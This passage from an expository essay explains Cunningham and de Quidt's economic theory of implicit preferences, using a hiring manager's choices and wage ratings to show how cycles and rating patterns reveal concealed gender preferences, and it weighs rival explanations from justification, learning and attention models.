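which is the condition from the figure 8 again, and κ must be +1. Cunningham and de Quidt call such a pair parallel convex scissors. The cancellation relies on Equivalence, which guarantees that the degree has the same influence in the man's comparisons as in the woman's.

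We can infer the implicit preference for men from the directions of the two wage changes only if they are opposite, but the amounts don't have to be equal. Suppose the manager also has an implicit preference against Yale that adds $1,500 to both changes. The man's wage then rises by $2,400 and the woman's by $600. From the directions alone, we could conclude only that the manager has an implicit preference about degrees or against Yale, and we would miss the one for men. If we assume that wages rise linearly with utility, we can subtract one change from the other. The difference is $1,800, the same as without the preference against Yale. It measures how much the gap between men and women shifts when the degrees differ, though it still doesn't separate the strength of the implicit preference from the influence of the comparison.

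Scissors can also refute the model. Suppose a woman with a Harvard PhD gets a higher wage when the man beside her has a Harvard MBA instead of a Harvard PhD. She differs from the man with the Yale MBA on all three attributes, so any implicit preferences that raise his wage should lower hers. If both wages rise, no list of κs can explain the result. A manager who proposes higher wages whenever two candidates have different degrees would produce this pattern.

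### When the comparator's gender changes

In 2016, Cunningham and de Quidt imagined a judge who gives a Black and a white defendant the same sentence when they appear together. The judge gives long sentences to a pair of Black defendants and short sentences to a pair of white defendants. The judge seems to favour white defendants, but Dilution alone doesn't justify that conclusion.

Dilution ranks two comparisons only if the attribute has the same status in both, either shared or different. Here the defendant's comparator changes from one race to the other, so race changes status and Dilution does not rank the two comparisons. The judge's sentences therefore show some implicit racial preference, but not which race it favours.

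The 2022 paper adds a third assumption for such cases, called Dominance of attribute k. It assumes that every attribute other than k has at least as much influence when its status matches k's (both shared, or both different) as when it doesn't. Cunningham and de Quidt think it is usually natural to let k be something the two options share, representing whatever the comparison holds constant. Race then has at least as much influence in a comparison of two white defendants as in a comparison of a white and a Black defendant, and the judge's sentences reveal an implicit preference for white defendants.

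The assumption has some intuitive support. A judge's leniency to two white defendants could be due to their race or to any of the many other things they have in common, but if the judge is more lenient to a white defendant than to a Black one with the same record, race is the obvious explanation. For two of their three psychological explanations of implicit preferences, Cunningham and de Quidt prove that the assumption holds under a demanding condition, that there is at least as much uncertainty about the value of k, measured by its variance, as about all the other attributes combined. Their reanalysis of recommended welfare awards depends on this assumption, because the second applicant's race varies there too.

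Dominance also narrows the explanations for the $900 rise in the man's wage. If k is shared, the degree loses influence once it is no longer shared. An implicit preference for MBAs would then have lowered his wage, so any implicit preference over degrees must favor PhDs.

In the 2016 draft, a stronger version of Dilution for ratings implied that an attribute loses influence when it stops being shared. Separating the two assumptions makes it easier to see which results depend on the more doubtful one. The parallel scissors in the table don't depend on it, because gender differs in all four comparisons.

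### Rating a candidate alone

When the manager rates a candidate alone, there is no obvious comparator, so Cunningham and de Quidt treat the rating as a comparison of the candidate with himself, in which every attribute is shared. Dilution then implies that gender has at least as much influence as in any comparison between two men or two women. Dilution doesn't determine whether gender has more influence here than in comparisons between a man and a woman, but in all three of their psychological models an implicit preference has its greatest influence when an option is rated alone. Gender counts as "mixed" here, even though nothing differs, because without another candidate for comparison, the manager's feeling about a man's gender is hard to separate from his feeling about the rest of the application.

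Suppose gender has an influence of 1.5 in separate evaluation. The man with the MBA then has a utility of 1.5 and gets $51,500, while the woman with the MBA has a utility of −0.5 and gets $49,500. When the manager sees them together, the man gets $50,100 and the woman $50,900. His wage falls and hers rises. Cunningham and de Quidt proposed this opposite movement in 2016 as the test for comparing separate with joint evaluation.

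In practice, it can be hard to get a rating of one candidate alone. If the manager rates the woman a minute after the man, he may well compare the two. Cunningham and de Quidt suggest treating the candidate rated just before as the comparator, if that seems reasonable. Otherwise, the ratings need to come from different people or be far apart in time.

### When a choice contradicts a rating

Now suppose the manager picks the woman with the MBA over the man with the MBA, but gives the man the higher wage when rating each candidate alone. Each of Cunningham and de Quidt's worked examples uses only choices or only ratings, but the same algebra works for a mixture because both can be written as inequalities between utilities.

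1. The woman wins the direct choice: v(woman) − v(man) − 2κθ_direct > 0
2. The man gets the higher separate rating: v(man) − v(woman) + 2κθ_separate > 0

Adding the two inequalities cancels the explicit values. Dividing by 2 leaves

κ(θ_separate − θ_direct) > 0

If gender has more influence in separate evaluation than in a direct choice, κ must be +1, which means the manager implicitly prefers men. In the example, the woman wins the choice by 0.8 and the man leads the ratings by 2. These margins add up to 2.8, which equals 2 × (1.5 − 0.1).

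This takes one choice and two ratings, while the figure 8 took four choices. It also works however much the manager cares about degrees, because the two candidates have the same one, and so it avoids the figure 8's most awkward requirement. His explicit preference for women still has to be moderate. With these influences, the conflict appears if a woman's explicit advantage is between 0.2 and 3, a wider range than the figure 8 allows.

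This inference needs two things that the figure 8 did not. One is that θ_separate is greater than θ_direct. Dilution cannot guarantee this ranking, because gender is shared when a candidate is rated alone but differs between the candidates in the choice. Dominance can guarantee it if k is shared. Alternatively, a researcher can adopt one of the psychological models. If the ranking were reversed, the same answers would reveal an implicit preference for women.

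The other assumption is that choices and ratings express the same underlying utility. Suppose instead that the manager hires whomever he would rather work with, but sets wages by what he thinks other firms would pay. If he believes that other firms pay men more, he can pick the woman and still propose a higher wage for the man without any implicit preference. The explicit values in the two inequalities would then be different quantities, so they would not cancel. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers seem to have violated this assumption by using one procedure to choose between bets and another to price them.

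A researcher can remove this second problem by asking for wages throughout. If the manager assigns the woman the higher wage when seeing both candidates together, and assigns the man the higher wage when seeing them one at a time, the inequalities are the same as before but the scale doesn't change.

Evaluability remains another possible explanation. Hsee and colleagues favour it for many differences between joint and separate evaluation, and Cunningham and de Quidt accept that it could produce them. Suppose the manager explicitly prefers women but finds gender harder to take into account when he sees only one candidate. He might propose $50,400 for the man alone and $50,600 for the woman alone, then $50,100 and $50,900 when he sees them together. Because the man's wage falls and the woman's rises, under the 2016 test he would appear to have an implicit preference for men, even though he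 has only become more sensitive to gender. Lower sensitivity can shrink the woman's lead, but it can't put the man ahead when the candidates differ only in gender. A reversal between two such candidates is therefore much better evidence of an implicit preference than a change in the gap.

Most of the known reversals don't meet this standard, because the options differ in two ways. In the dispute between neighbours, the unequal settlement paid the participant more and did better in direct comparison, but the equal split did better when people rated the settlements singly. If one person gave both answers, we could add the inequalities and infer an implicit preference for either equality or receiving less money. The second is hard to believe, so within the model we would settle on equality, but evaluability could still explain the reversal.

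### What ratings can reveal that choices can't

A strong explicit preference between the degrees hides a figure 8 in the manager's choices, but not the scissors in the ratings. Whether the manager valued a PhD 1.5 or 20 units more than an MBA, the man with the MBA would still get $50,100 when rated beside a woman with an MBA and $51,000 beside a woman with a PhD. Ratings can therefore reveal implicit preferences that are too weak to change any decision.

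They can also come from groups in which everyone has the same gender, whereas a choice between two men reveals nothing about gender. If a man's wage fell and a woman's rose when a comparator of the same gender changed from having the same degree to having a different one, this would indicate an implicit preference for men, because gender loses influence when the pair shares fewer other attributes. (The 2016 draft gives the opposite direction for this case, which contradicts its own assumption.) Cunningham and de Quidt suspect this is the weakest of their tests, because gender doesn't vary within either pair.

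Two attributes give four kinds of candidate, and each can be rated beside any of the four, including a copy of itself. Cunningham and de Quidt count ten separate tests for an implicit gender preference that these 16 ratings allow. If some tests indicate a preference for men and others a preference for women, the model is wrong.

A manager has to consider both candidates to choose between them, but he can propose a wage for one while ignoring the other. His ratings would then be the same whoever the other candidate was, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that he has no implicit preferences. Ratings may also be a poor guide to what people would do in settings where they normally choose.

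### Averages across different people

Asking one person for every rating might make the purpose of a study obvious, so researchers often give each participant a single pair. Average ratings can still be informative. Cunningham and de Quidt show that, under certain conditions, the average rating of a target is

average v(x) + Σ x_i κ̄_i θ_i(x, z)

where κ̄_i is the average direction of the implicit preference for attribute i among the participants. The explicit values and the directions may vary from person to person. The conditions are that participants see the different pairs at random, that ratings rise in a straight line with utility, and that the influences are the same for everyone. The straight line matters because an average depends on the size of each rating and not only on the order.

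For example, suppose half the managers implicitly prefer men, a quarter implicitly prefer women and a quarter have no implicit gender preference. Then κ̄ is 0.25, and the average wage of the man with the MBA rises by $225 instead of $900. A positive κ̄ shows that at least some managers implicitly prefer men. It shows the direction of every manager's implicit preference only if all those preferences run in the same direction. If equal numbers implicitly preferred men and women, the average would not change, even if every manager had an implicit preference. If the strength of the influence also varies, managers who are more strongly influenced by their implicit preference count for more in the average.

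Choices from different people are much harder to combine, because majorities can choose in a cycle even when no individual does. For example, if a third of people rank three candidates A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. In a figure 8, someone with a consistent ranking can make at most three of the four choices in the direction of the cycle. We can therefore conclude that somebody chooses in a cycle only if, on average across the four choices, more than three quarters of people choose in that direction, and few populations are likely to be so uniform.

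Implicit preferences are easier to identify if people agree about the direct comparisons. Suppose everyone is indifferent between a man and a woman with the same degree. Then, without implicit preferences, the proportion of people who choose the MBA over the PhD should be the same whether the man or the woman has the MBA. Any difference beyond chance would reveal an implicit preference, even without a three-quarters majority.

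Cunningham and de Quidt also warn against treating choices as ratings. In a hiring experiment by Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, participants made choices, although the conditions were called joint and separate evaluation. They saw either one candidate or two, and could always take a random draw from a pool instead. Someone who ranks a strong candidate above a weak one, and both above the pool, would hire either candidate if shown only that one, but would never hire the weak one if shown both. Past performance would then seem to matter more in joint evaluation, even though this person's ranking is the same in both conditions.

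A conflict between direct choices and separate ratings can be misread in a similar way if the choices and ratings come from different people. Suppose 70 out of 100 managers value the woman 1 unit more than the man, the other 30 value the man 5 units more than the woman, and none has an implicit preference. The woman wins 70% of the choices, but the man's average wage is $800 higher, because the strength of managers' preferences affects the average wage but not the share of choices. The same could happen if one group ranked a language model's answers and another group rated them. If managers are randomly assigned, it is better to compare the average wages from those who saw both candidates with the average wages from those who saw only one. In this example, the man's average wage is $800 higher in both cases.

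## Three explanations of why mixing attributes changes the decision

We need a reason to believe dilution, because it determines which of the manager's two attitudes to gender we call implicit. Cunningham and de Quidt argued briefly in 2016 that a decision that mixes attributes is less "revealing" about a person's preferences. Their 2022 paper develops three models of a person who would behave this way. In the first, the person follows a rule. In the second, they care what other people infer from their choice, and in the third, they try to correct an unconscious association. All three models can produce the figure 8, but they differ in what they identify as the implicit preference, and they predict different behaviour when the manager's circumstances change.

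### A rule that lapses when other things differ

Suppose the manager would rather hire men but follows the rule "all else equal, choose the woman". The rule can be a personal moral commitment, or an employer may impose it. Cunningham and de Quidt mention the Norwegian School of Economics, whose job advertisements routinely promise to prefer women over equally qualified men.

Let g be how much the manager truly values a candidate and r the strength of the rule. If the candidates differ only in gender, his utility is g + r for the woman and g − r for the man. If their degrees differ too, the rule no longer applies and his utility is g.

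Suppose he truly values any man at 1 and any woman at 0, and r is 0.9. His utilities are then 0.9 for the woman and 0.1 for the man when their degrees match, and 0 for the woman and 1 for the man when they differ. The first figure 8 example has the same utilities, but there the manager explicitly preferred women. To fit the rule follower into the general formula, Cunningham and de Quidt count the rule as part of his explicit values, which are then 0.9 for a woman and 0.1 for a man. His implicit preference for men has an influence of 0 when the rule applies and 0.9 when it doesn't. In this model, the implicit preference is a true preference that a rule sometimes overrides.

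The rule favouring women stops applying entirely once the candidates' degrees differ, so a difference in college as well has no further effect. But a difference that has its own rule doesn't stop the first rule from applying. Suppose the manager must also favour Black candidates, all else equal. He then has to choose a Black woman over a white man with the same degree, because both rules still apply. If he is choosing between a white woman and a Black man, the stronger rule counts for more.

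### A choice that reveals less to an observer

The second manager also prefers men but wants to appear to prefer women. The observer may be a colleague, or the manager himself when he later looks back on what he did.

In the model, the observer starts with no idea which gender the manager prefers. The observer's belief about the manager's taste for each attribute is a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. After seeing one choice, the observer revises the estimate of the manager's gender preference, towards the gender he picked, by

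0.8 × σ²_gender / √(sum of σ² over all attributes that differ)

The 0.8 is the average of the upper half of a standard bell curve. If the observer is equally uncertain about every attribute, the estimate moves by 0.8σ when only gender differs, 0.56σ when the degree differs too, and 0.46σ when the college differs as well. The estimate moves less each time because every added difference is another possible motive for the choice.

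Suppose the manager truly values a man 1 unit more than a woman and doesn't care about degrees. In a direct choice, picking the woman improves his reputation by 0.6 and picking the man damages it by 0.6, so the woman comes out ahead by 0.2. When the degrees differ, both reputational effects shrink to 0.42, and the man comes out ahead by 0.15. The implicit preference is again a true preference, but here the manager conceals it when a choice would reveal it.

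The figure 8 appears here only if the reputational effect of a direct choice is between 0.5 and 0.71. Below that range the manager always picks the man, and above it he always picks the woman. If the observer's standard deviation for degrees is three times as large as for gender, the upper limit rises to 1.58, because a difference in degrees then hides the manager's motive better.

Cunningham and de Quidt call the model's two assumptions about the observer quite strong. One is that the observer expects the manager to be indifferent between the candidates. Without this assumption, a mixed choice can reveal more than a direct one. In their example, a manager who picks a man with a PhD over a woman with a Nobel prize reveals more about his gender preference than one who picks the same man over a woman with a PhD. This is a second reason to study choices between evenly matched options.

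The other assumption is that the observer doesn't realise that the manager cares about his reputation. An observer who did realise this would expect him to pick women, and so would learn more from the choice of a man than from the choice of a woman, which violates Equivalence. Cunningham and de Quidt think their conclusions should survive small departures from both assumptions, but many people who watch hiring decisions know that managers want to look fair.

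Their version for ratings needs neither assumption. The manager proposes a wage for each of two candidates and pays a cost for departing from his true valuations. The observer sees both wages. The gap between them carries information about attributes on which the candidates differ, and their sum carries information about shared attributes. The influence of an implicit gender preference is

|λ| × (1 − σ²_gender / sum of σ² over attributes with the same status)

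where λ is how much the manager cares about the observer's estimate of his gender preference. With equal uncertainty, the influence is 0 in a direct comparison, half of |λ| when one more attribute differs, and two thirds when two more do. The observer can know that the manager is shading his wages and subtract the expected amount. The manager still shades them, because if he stopped, the observer would subtract that amount anyway and conclude that he favours men more than he does.

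### What ratings fail to show about true preferences

For both of these managers, a figure 8 is evidence of a true preference for men, because the manager has to choose the man in the mixed choices despite any remaining rule or reputational concern. The parallel scissors in the ratings are weaker evidence, because they can appear even when the manager prefers women. Suppose a manager values women at 1 and men at 0, but follows a rule to add 0.9 to a woman's rating and subtract 0.9 from a man's when they are otherwise identical. When the comparator's degree changes from the same one to a different one, the woman's rating falls from 1.9 to 1 and the man's rises from −0.9 to 0.

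By Cunningham and de Quidt's definition, this manager implicitly prefers men, since an implicit preference always has the opposite sign to the rule. But he actually prefers women, and the rule only made him exaggerate that preference. A signaller who likes women and wants to appear to like them more than he does would produce the same scissors. Ratings are therefore evidence of a concealed preference for men only if the man is also favored in the mixed comparisons.

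### An association that conscious judgement cannot isolate

The third manager forms an overall impression of each candidate, and part of that impression comes from an unconscious association between men and quality. He isn't hiding anything or obeying a rule. He believes gender is irrelevant to the job and would like to remove its effect, but he is conscious only of the two overall impressions, so he has to guess how much of each came from gender.

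If the candidates differ only in gender, the guess is easy, because gender must account for the whole gap between his impressions. If their degrees differ too, some of the gap might reflect a sound feeling about degrees, and he corrects only part of it. The formula, which builds on an earlier model of Cunningham's, is

u = g + x_gender × λ × π̄

where g is what he consciously knows about the candidate's value, λ is now the strength of the association, and π̄ is the weight it gets after correction. For each attribute there is a weight π that he thinks its association deserves: 0 for gender and 1, meaning full weight, for the degree. When he can't separate the attributes, he applies an average of their weights, giving more importance to attributes whose associations he is more uncertain about.

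With equal uncertainty, π̄ is 0 when only gender differs, one half when the degree also differs, and two thirds when the college differs too. Suppose the uncorrected association would put the man 3 units ahead, while the manager consciously values a woman 1 unit more. When only gender differs, none of the association remains and the woman wins by 1 unit. When the degree also differs, half of the association remains and the man wins by 0.5 units.

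This implicit preference is an association that the manager would reject if he were aware of it. His preference for women also comes from a different source than the other two managers' does. He can remove the association but not reverse it, so he would be indifferent in the direct choices unless he had some conscious reason to favour women.

The direction of the association isn't certain either. A manager might think an association deserves more weight than his first impression gives it, so that π is above 1. Suppose he associates women with quality by 1 unit and wants to double the weight of that association, but he also has conscious reasons to value men 1.75 units more. In a direct choice, the association counts for 2 and the woman wins by 0.25. When the degrees differ, it counts for 1.5 and the man wins by 0.25. The figure 8 shows an implicit preference for men, even though his unconscious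 association favours women.

A more serious problem is that this model generally violates Dilution, because mixing attributes can weaken an association as well as strengthen it. Suppose the manager wants to halve his association with gender and ignore his association with good looks entirely. If the candidates differ only in gender, the gender association gets a weight of one half. If they differ in gender and degree, it gets three quarters, but if they differ in gender and looks, it gets one quarter.

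Cunningham and de Quidt prove that Dilution holds if only one attribute has an association or needs a correction, and report that it also holds if the options have exactly two attributes. But a manager may have unconscious associations about both gender and race, and almost all real applicants have more than two attributes. The explanation closest to what psychologists mean by implicit bias therefore gives Dilution the least support.

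### Observations that would separate the explanations

We can't tell from the four choices in a figure 8 which of the three managers made them. Cunningham and de Quidt point out that the models make different predictions when people choose among three or more options, and the formulas imply several other differences.

| Change | Rule follower | Signaller | Manager with an association |
|---|---|---|---|
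| Nobody can see his choices | Cycle remains if the rule is personal | Picks the man every time | Cycle remains |
| The employer abolishes the rule | Picks the man every time | Cycle remains | Cycle remains |
| He learns how strong his association is | Cycle remains | Cycle remains | Picks the woman every time |
| College differs as well as degree | Man's lead stays the same | Man's lead grows | Man's lead grows |

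The cycle disappears in opposite directions. Privacy or the end of a rule frees the first two managers to pick the man, while self-knowledge lets the third pick the woman he consciously prefers. So the direction of the change would indicate whether the mixed choices or the direct ones are closer to what the person would choose without the obstacle. (Which of them deserves to be followed is a further question.)

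None of these tests can separate the explanations alone. Privacy doesn't change the choices of a manager who is signalling to his later self, and it may change those of a manager who obeys an employer's rule only for fear of getting caught. Abolishing a rule may also change how colleagues regard a manager who hires men. A manager who learns that a researcher has measured his association may start picking women because he feels watched. A researcher would have to combine the tests, for example by abolishing the rule for some managers whose choices are already private.

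Varying how much one observer sees can also separate the signaller from the rule follower. An observer who sees all four choices can make the same inference as the researcher, so the mixed choices no longer hide anything. A signaller who knows this has less reason to produce the cycle, but a rule follower can keep choosing as before. This test is less useful for the manager with an association, since he might remember his earlier impressions and use them to work out his association.

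Suppose the manager chooses among a woman with an MBA, a man with an MBA and a man with a PhD. All three managers would pick the man with the PhD if the woman were the only other candidate.

- The rule follower still can. The rule forbids choosing the man with the MBA, because an otherwise identical woman is available, but no woman with a PhD is.
- The manager with an association picks the woman. Her presence beside an otherwise identical man lets him measure the association and remove it from his impression of the other man too.
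- The signaller could go either way. Rejecting the man with the MBA makes it look as if he picked the PhD for the degree, which gives him better cover. But picking the woman now earns him more credit, because he passed over an identical man for her.

This happens because the models differ in what the influence depends on. For someone with an unconscious association, it depends on which candidates are available, since every additional impression is a clue. In the other two models, it depends on which candidate the manager picks and which he rejects. The distinction makes no difference with two candidates, so Cunningham and de Quidt limit their general definition of an implicit preference to comparisons of two options.

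### Choosing the best option one can justify

Other economists have modelled people who pick the option they like best among those they can justify. The rule follower fits these models if the penalty for breaking the rule is infinite. Options in these models have no attributes, so a preference inferred from one set of candidates doesn't extend to new candidates. However, the models do make predictions for menus of three or more options.

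These models differ in what counts as a justification. Manzini and Mariotti use a single relation that eliminates some options before the true preference picks among the rest. Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni allow several relations, called rationales, that don't have to be transitive. *A Model of Justification* (Ridout 2020) requires each justification to be a complete and transitive ranking that a good and reasonable person might hold. An option is justifiable if at least one such ranking places it first among the available options.

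To find out what explains a cycle of choices between pairs, Ridout also looks at the choice from all three options. Suppose the manager picks the woman with the MBA over the man with the MBA, the man with the MBA over the man with the PhD, and the man with the PhD over the woman with the MBA.

His true ranking must conflict with at least one of these choices. It can't conflict with two. If he could never justify his first choice over his second, or his second over his third, then every acceptable ranking would put the third above the first, and he would have to pick the third over the first as well. The choices would then form a consistent ranking instead of a cycle. So there was one conflict, in which his least favourite candidate beat his favourite. When all three are available, the favourite is still unjustifiable, and he picks the candidate in the middle. That pick therefore reveals the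 whole ranking:

| His pick from all three | His true ranking, best first | The choice he can't justify |
|---|---|---|
| Man with PhD | Man with MBA, man with PhD, woman with MBA | Man with MBA over woman with MBA |
| Woman with MBA | Man with PhD, woman with MBA, man with MBA | Man with PhD over man with MBA |
| Man with MBA | Woman with MBA, man with MBA, man with PhD | Woman with MBA over man with PhD |

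The same three choices between pairs form a right triangle, from which Cunningham and de Quidt would infer an implicit preference for men, for PhDs or for both. The first row of the table fits a hidden preference for men, and the second fits one for PhDs. In the third row, the constraint applies to the mixed choice, and the direct choices express what the manager truly prefers. Ridout's model allows this because it doesn't assume Dilution. In that case, a researcher who relied on Dilution would wrongly infer that the manager was holding back a preference for men or PhDs.

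Ridout's inference can also fail, because something other than a need for justification may have caused the cycle. The manager with an unconscious association picks the woman from the menu of three because that menu lets him isolate his bias. If he also slightly prefers MBAs, he makes all three of the choices between pairs as well. Ridout's method would then wrongly attribute to him a secret preference for PhDs.

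Requiring justifications to be transitive makes Ridout's model more restrictive than Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni's. According to Ridout, if the manager picks the man with the PhD from all three, their model implies only that he prefers the man with the MBA to the man with the PhD, so he might still like the woman best. Their model also allows a case they describe, in which a shopper would buy either of two encyclopedias if it were the only one available but buys neither when the shop has both. Ridout's model excludes this case, and Ridout doubts that a need for excuses could explain it, since the shopper would need an excuse for not buying something he wants.

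In the 2007 version of Manzini and Mariotti's model, which Ridout discusses, a person who chooses one option over each of the others in pairs must also choose it from the full menu. Ridout's model doesn't require this, because it lets people use different excuses for different pairs. Suppose someone has to divide $30 that three people earned together, and prefers to keep $12, give $12 to the highest earner and give $6 to the lowest. They can cite equality to justify this over keeping $10 and giving the highest earner $14 and the lowest $6. They can cite rewarding performance to justify it over $10 each. But when all three divisions are available, neither excuse justifies keeping $12, because someone who cared about equality would choose $10 each and someone who cared about performance would give the highest earner $14.

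Ridout also provides another form of the privacy test by extending the model to settings that put more or less pressure on people to justify themselves. The true preference should stay the same across settings, while the set of acceptable justifications should shrink as the pressure rises. With no pressure, a manager with the first ranking in the table picks his favourite every time. Under moderate pressure, he can't justify choosing the man with the MBA over an otherwise identical woman, but he can still justify choosing the man with the PhD, so his choices form a cycle. If more pressure makes him pick the woman from all three, the model implies that he must also pick her over the man with the PhD, which removes the cycle. A researcher who observed him only under very strict or very relaxed conditions would find consistent choices in either case, but they would suggest opposite attitudes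 to women.

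## What the inference assumes, and what else could produce the pattern

Dilution determines only which of the manager's two attitudes to gender we call implicit. To conclude that an implicit preference produced the figure 8 at all, we also have to assume that implicit preferences add up without interacting, that one candidate doesn't affect what the manager believes about another, and that his answers aren't slips.

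### Tastes for combinations

Suppose the manager from the original example, who explicitly values any woman 1 unit more than any man, also thinks women with MBAs are especially good at the job, so he adds a bonus to their explicit value. Everything else stays the same.

| Choice | No bonus | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with MBA or man with MBA | Woman, by 0.8 | Woman, by 1.3 | Woman, by 2.3 |
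| Man with MBA or woman with PhD | Man, by 1 | Man, by 1 | Man, by 1 |
| Woman with PhD or man with PhD | Woman, by 0.8 | Woman, by 0.8 | Woman, by 0.8 |
| Man with PhD or woman with MBA | Man, by 1 | Man, by 0.5 | Woman, by 0.5 |

A fixed taste for a combination of attributes, such as being a woman with an MBA, gives that candidate the same bonus in both choices that include her. She must win one of them and lose the other for the cycle to occur, so the bonus cancels when we add up the margins. A large bonus can hide an implicit preference by breaking the cycle, but no bonus of this kind can create a cycle that a researcher would mistake for evidence of one.

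The inference can fail if the taste for a combination depends on the option it is compared with, which the separability assumption rules out. Suppose that assumption doesn't hold, and the manager's only implicit preference is for men with PhDs. His explicit values are 3 for the woman with the MBA, 2 for the man with the MBA, 1 for the woman with the PhD and 0 for the man with the PhD. The man with the PhD gets an extra 0.5 when he differs from the other candidate in only gender or degree, and an extra 4 when he differs in both.

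The woman with the MBA then beats the man with the MBA by 1, he beats the woman with the PhD by 1, she beats the man with the PhD by 0.5, and he beats the woman with the MBA by 1. This is the figure 8, and a researcher would conclude that the manager implicitly prefers men. But the manager doesn't have that preference when the man has an MBA, so a prediction about a new pair of MBAs from different colleges could easily be wrong.

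The damage is limited, though. Let each of the four candidates have an implicit bonus b of any size, and let the influence of these bonuses depend only on whether the comparison is direct or mixed. Adding up the four choices leaves

(θ_mixed − θ_direct) × [b(man, MBA) + b(man, PhD) − b(woman, MBA) − b(woman, PhD)] > 0

So under Dilution, the figure 8 still gives the right direction on average over the two degrees, but the direction may differ between them. The manager could implicitly prefer women among MBAs, as long as he implicitly prefers men more strongly among PhDs.

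Researchers can sometimes detect interactions. If a bonus for men with PhDs has more influence when only the degree differs than when only gender differs, it can produce a square cycle, which separable implicit preferences can't. The same four candidates can't produce both patterns, because in a square cycle the manager picks a man in one of the two direct gender choices. A researcher would therefore have to look for square cycles among other candidates. Cunningham and de Quidt leave for future work a version of their theorem that assumes weaker separability.

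### Learning from the options

The economist Amartya Sen imagined someone who would rather have tea at an acquaintance's house than go home, but who goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is the same, but the guest has learned something about the host from the offer.

This can't happen in an uninformative choice set, because the chooser can't learn anything about how good any option is from the make-up of the set. Cunningham and de Quidt assume that the manager's pairs are all uninformative. This is a substantial assumption, because people who know little about a kind of option have good reason to learn from whatever examples they see, as McKenzie, Sher and colleagues argue in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (2018).

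One of their examples is a variant of Hsee's programmer problem. Students who saw one or both of the candidates estimated how many programs a low, an average and a high applicant would have written. Their estimates moved towards what they had seen. The researchers then gave each set of estimates to another student, who proposed a salary for a single candidate. These salaries reproduced the original reversal, even though nobody in the second group had seen two candidates together. Learning different things about the pool of applicants was therefore enough to produce the reversal, even if people weighed experience the same way in joint and separate evaluation.

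This kind of learning can also produce cycles. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment with three sound systems. The experimenters made up the systems' attributes so that nobody could know what a good score was.

| Attribute | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic range | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| Sound depth | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Acoustic power | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Someone who sees only A and B can reasonably conclude that A is good on two attributes and B on one, and choose A. By the same reasoning, B beats C and C beats A. Each choice is sensible given what the person has seen, as long as they don't remember the earlier pairs well enough to combine the information. When participants made these choices repeatedly, a third of them cycled significantly more often than someone switching between consistent rankings could. In a second task, in which some of the scores were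 missing, more than half did. (Someone who merely counts the attributes on which each system wins would make the same choices in the table, so the cycles alone don't prove that people were learning.)

The sound systems don't form a figure 8, because every pair differs on all three attributes and no comparison is more mixed than another. But beliefs can also produce the hiring cycle. Suppose the manager has no implicit preferences, values a woman 1 unit more than a man, and believes that whichever degree men usually hold is worth 2 units more than the other. He doesn't know which degree men usually hold, so he guesses from the two candidates he is comparing.

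- If both have the same degree, his belief makes no difference, and he picks the woman by 1.
- If the man has the PhD and the woman the MBA, he guesses that the PhD is the male degree. The man gains 2 and wins by 1.
- If the man has the MBA and the woman the PhD, he guesses the opposite, and the man again wins by 1.

Ratings wouldn't reveal the problem, because a man's MBA would seem more valuable beside a woman with a PhD, and a woman's MBA would seem less valuable beside a man with a PhD. The wages would then form the same parallel scissors that an implicit preference for men produces.

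If we place no limits on what people can infer from a menu, we can explain any choices. Suppose the manager thinks that whoever arranges the interviews shows him A beside B only on days when A is better, B beside C only on days when B is better, and C beside A only on days when C is better. It is then rational for him to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. His beliefs don't contradict one another, because each is about a different situation. We could invent such a belief for every pair, and these beliefs would explain even a square cycle, which is supposed to refute the implicit preference model. We therefore need some assumption about inference, and the question is whether this one is reasonable for hiring.

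Cunningham and de Quidt call the belief-based explanation a stretch, because being a man would have to count against a candidate while making whatever goes with being a man more valuable. They also think people have little to learn from a menu about attributes they already know well.

That odd combination seems plausible to me, since a manager may want to hire more women and also have noticed that the qualifications men tend to hold lead to better-paid jobs.

 

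The point about familiarity is more persuasive. An experienced manager knows who tends to hold MBAs. A manager who makes all four choices also sees each degree with both a man and a woman, so he would have to forget the earlier pairs to keep changing his guess.

Still, people seem to learn from menus of consumer products. McKenzie and colleagues describe a study by Prelec and others of how adding a third product changes people's choices between two. Participants first compared their own tastes with other people's and estimated how good each product was relative to the market. Their estimates changed with the set of products they saw, and these changes accounted for most of the third product's effect on what they chose a week later. So it is safer to test for inference than to assume it doesn't happen. A researcher could ask some managers how much each degree is worth after they have seen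 a pair, and check whether they value the MBA more when the man has it. The researcher could also tell all the managers in advance who holds each degree and how well they perform. If the figure 8 persists, the managers' guesses about degrees are unlikely to be the cause.

### Changing how much an attribute counts

Many theories of choice allow the weight of an attribute to depend on the options. In some, people pay more attention to an attribute when the options differ widely on it, while in others a wide range makes any given difference seem smaller. Cunningham and de Quidt show that such theories can't produce a figure 8 if the weight of an attribute depends only on how the options score on that attribute.

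Each of the four choices is between one man and one woman, so the woman's advantage from gender has to be the same every time. Call it d. Let m be the advantage of an MBA over a PhD, which can be negative. The man wins both mixed choices only if

- m − d > 0, when he has the MBA, and
- −m − d > 0, when he has the PhD.

Adding these gives −2d > 0, so d must be negative, but the woman wins the direct choices, which requires d to be positive. Salience theory, in which people overweight whatever stands out, doesn't treat each attribute separately in this way, but as far as Cunningham and de Quidt know, it can't produce cycles in choices between pairs with two attributes either.

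The same argument applies to Amos Tversky's additive difference model, in which people compare options one attribute at a time and add up the differences. Ranyard and Taylor develop a simplified version in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*. The model can produce cycles when attributes take many values, for instance if someone ignores several small differences that add up to a large one. This can't happen with gender when it takes only two values, because the difference between a man and a woman is the same size in every choice.

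Inattention is a more serious rival explanation, because gender could carry less weight when the degrees differ and the choice becomes more complex. But if the woman's advantage shrinks to half of d, the inequalities for the two mixed choices add up to −d > 0, which is still impossible. The man could be ahead in both only if the weight changed sign, and paying less attention would shrink the weight without reversing it. Evaluability fails as an explanation for the same reason.

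But the manager might ignore gender completely when the degrees differ, and also be indifferent between the degrees. He would then be indifferent in both mixed choices. The theorem requires only one strict choice in a cycle, so it would imply that he has an implicit preference for men. Cunningham and de Quidt acknowledge that inattention could produce a figure 8 with indifferences in this way, though they know of no model of inattention with this feature.

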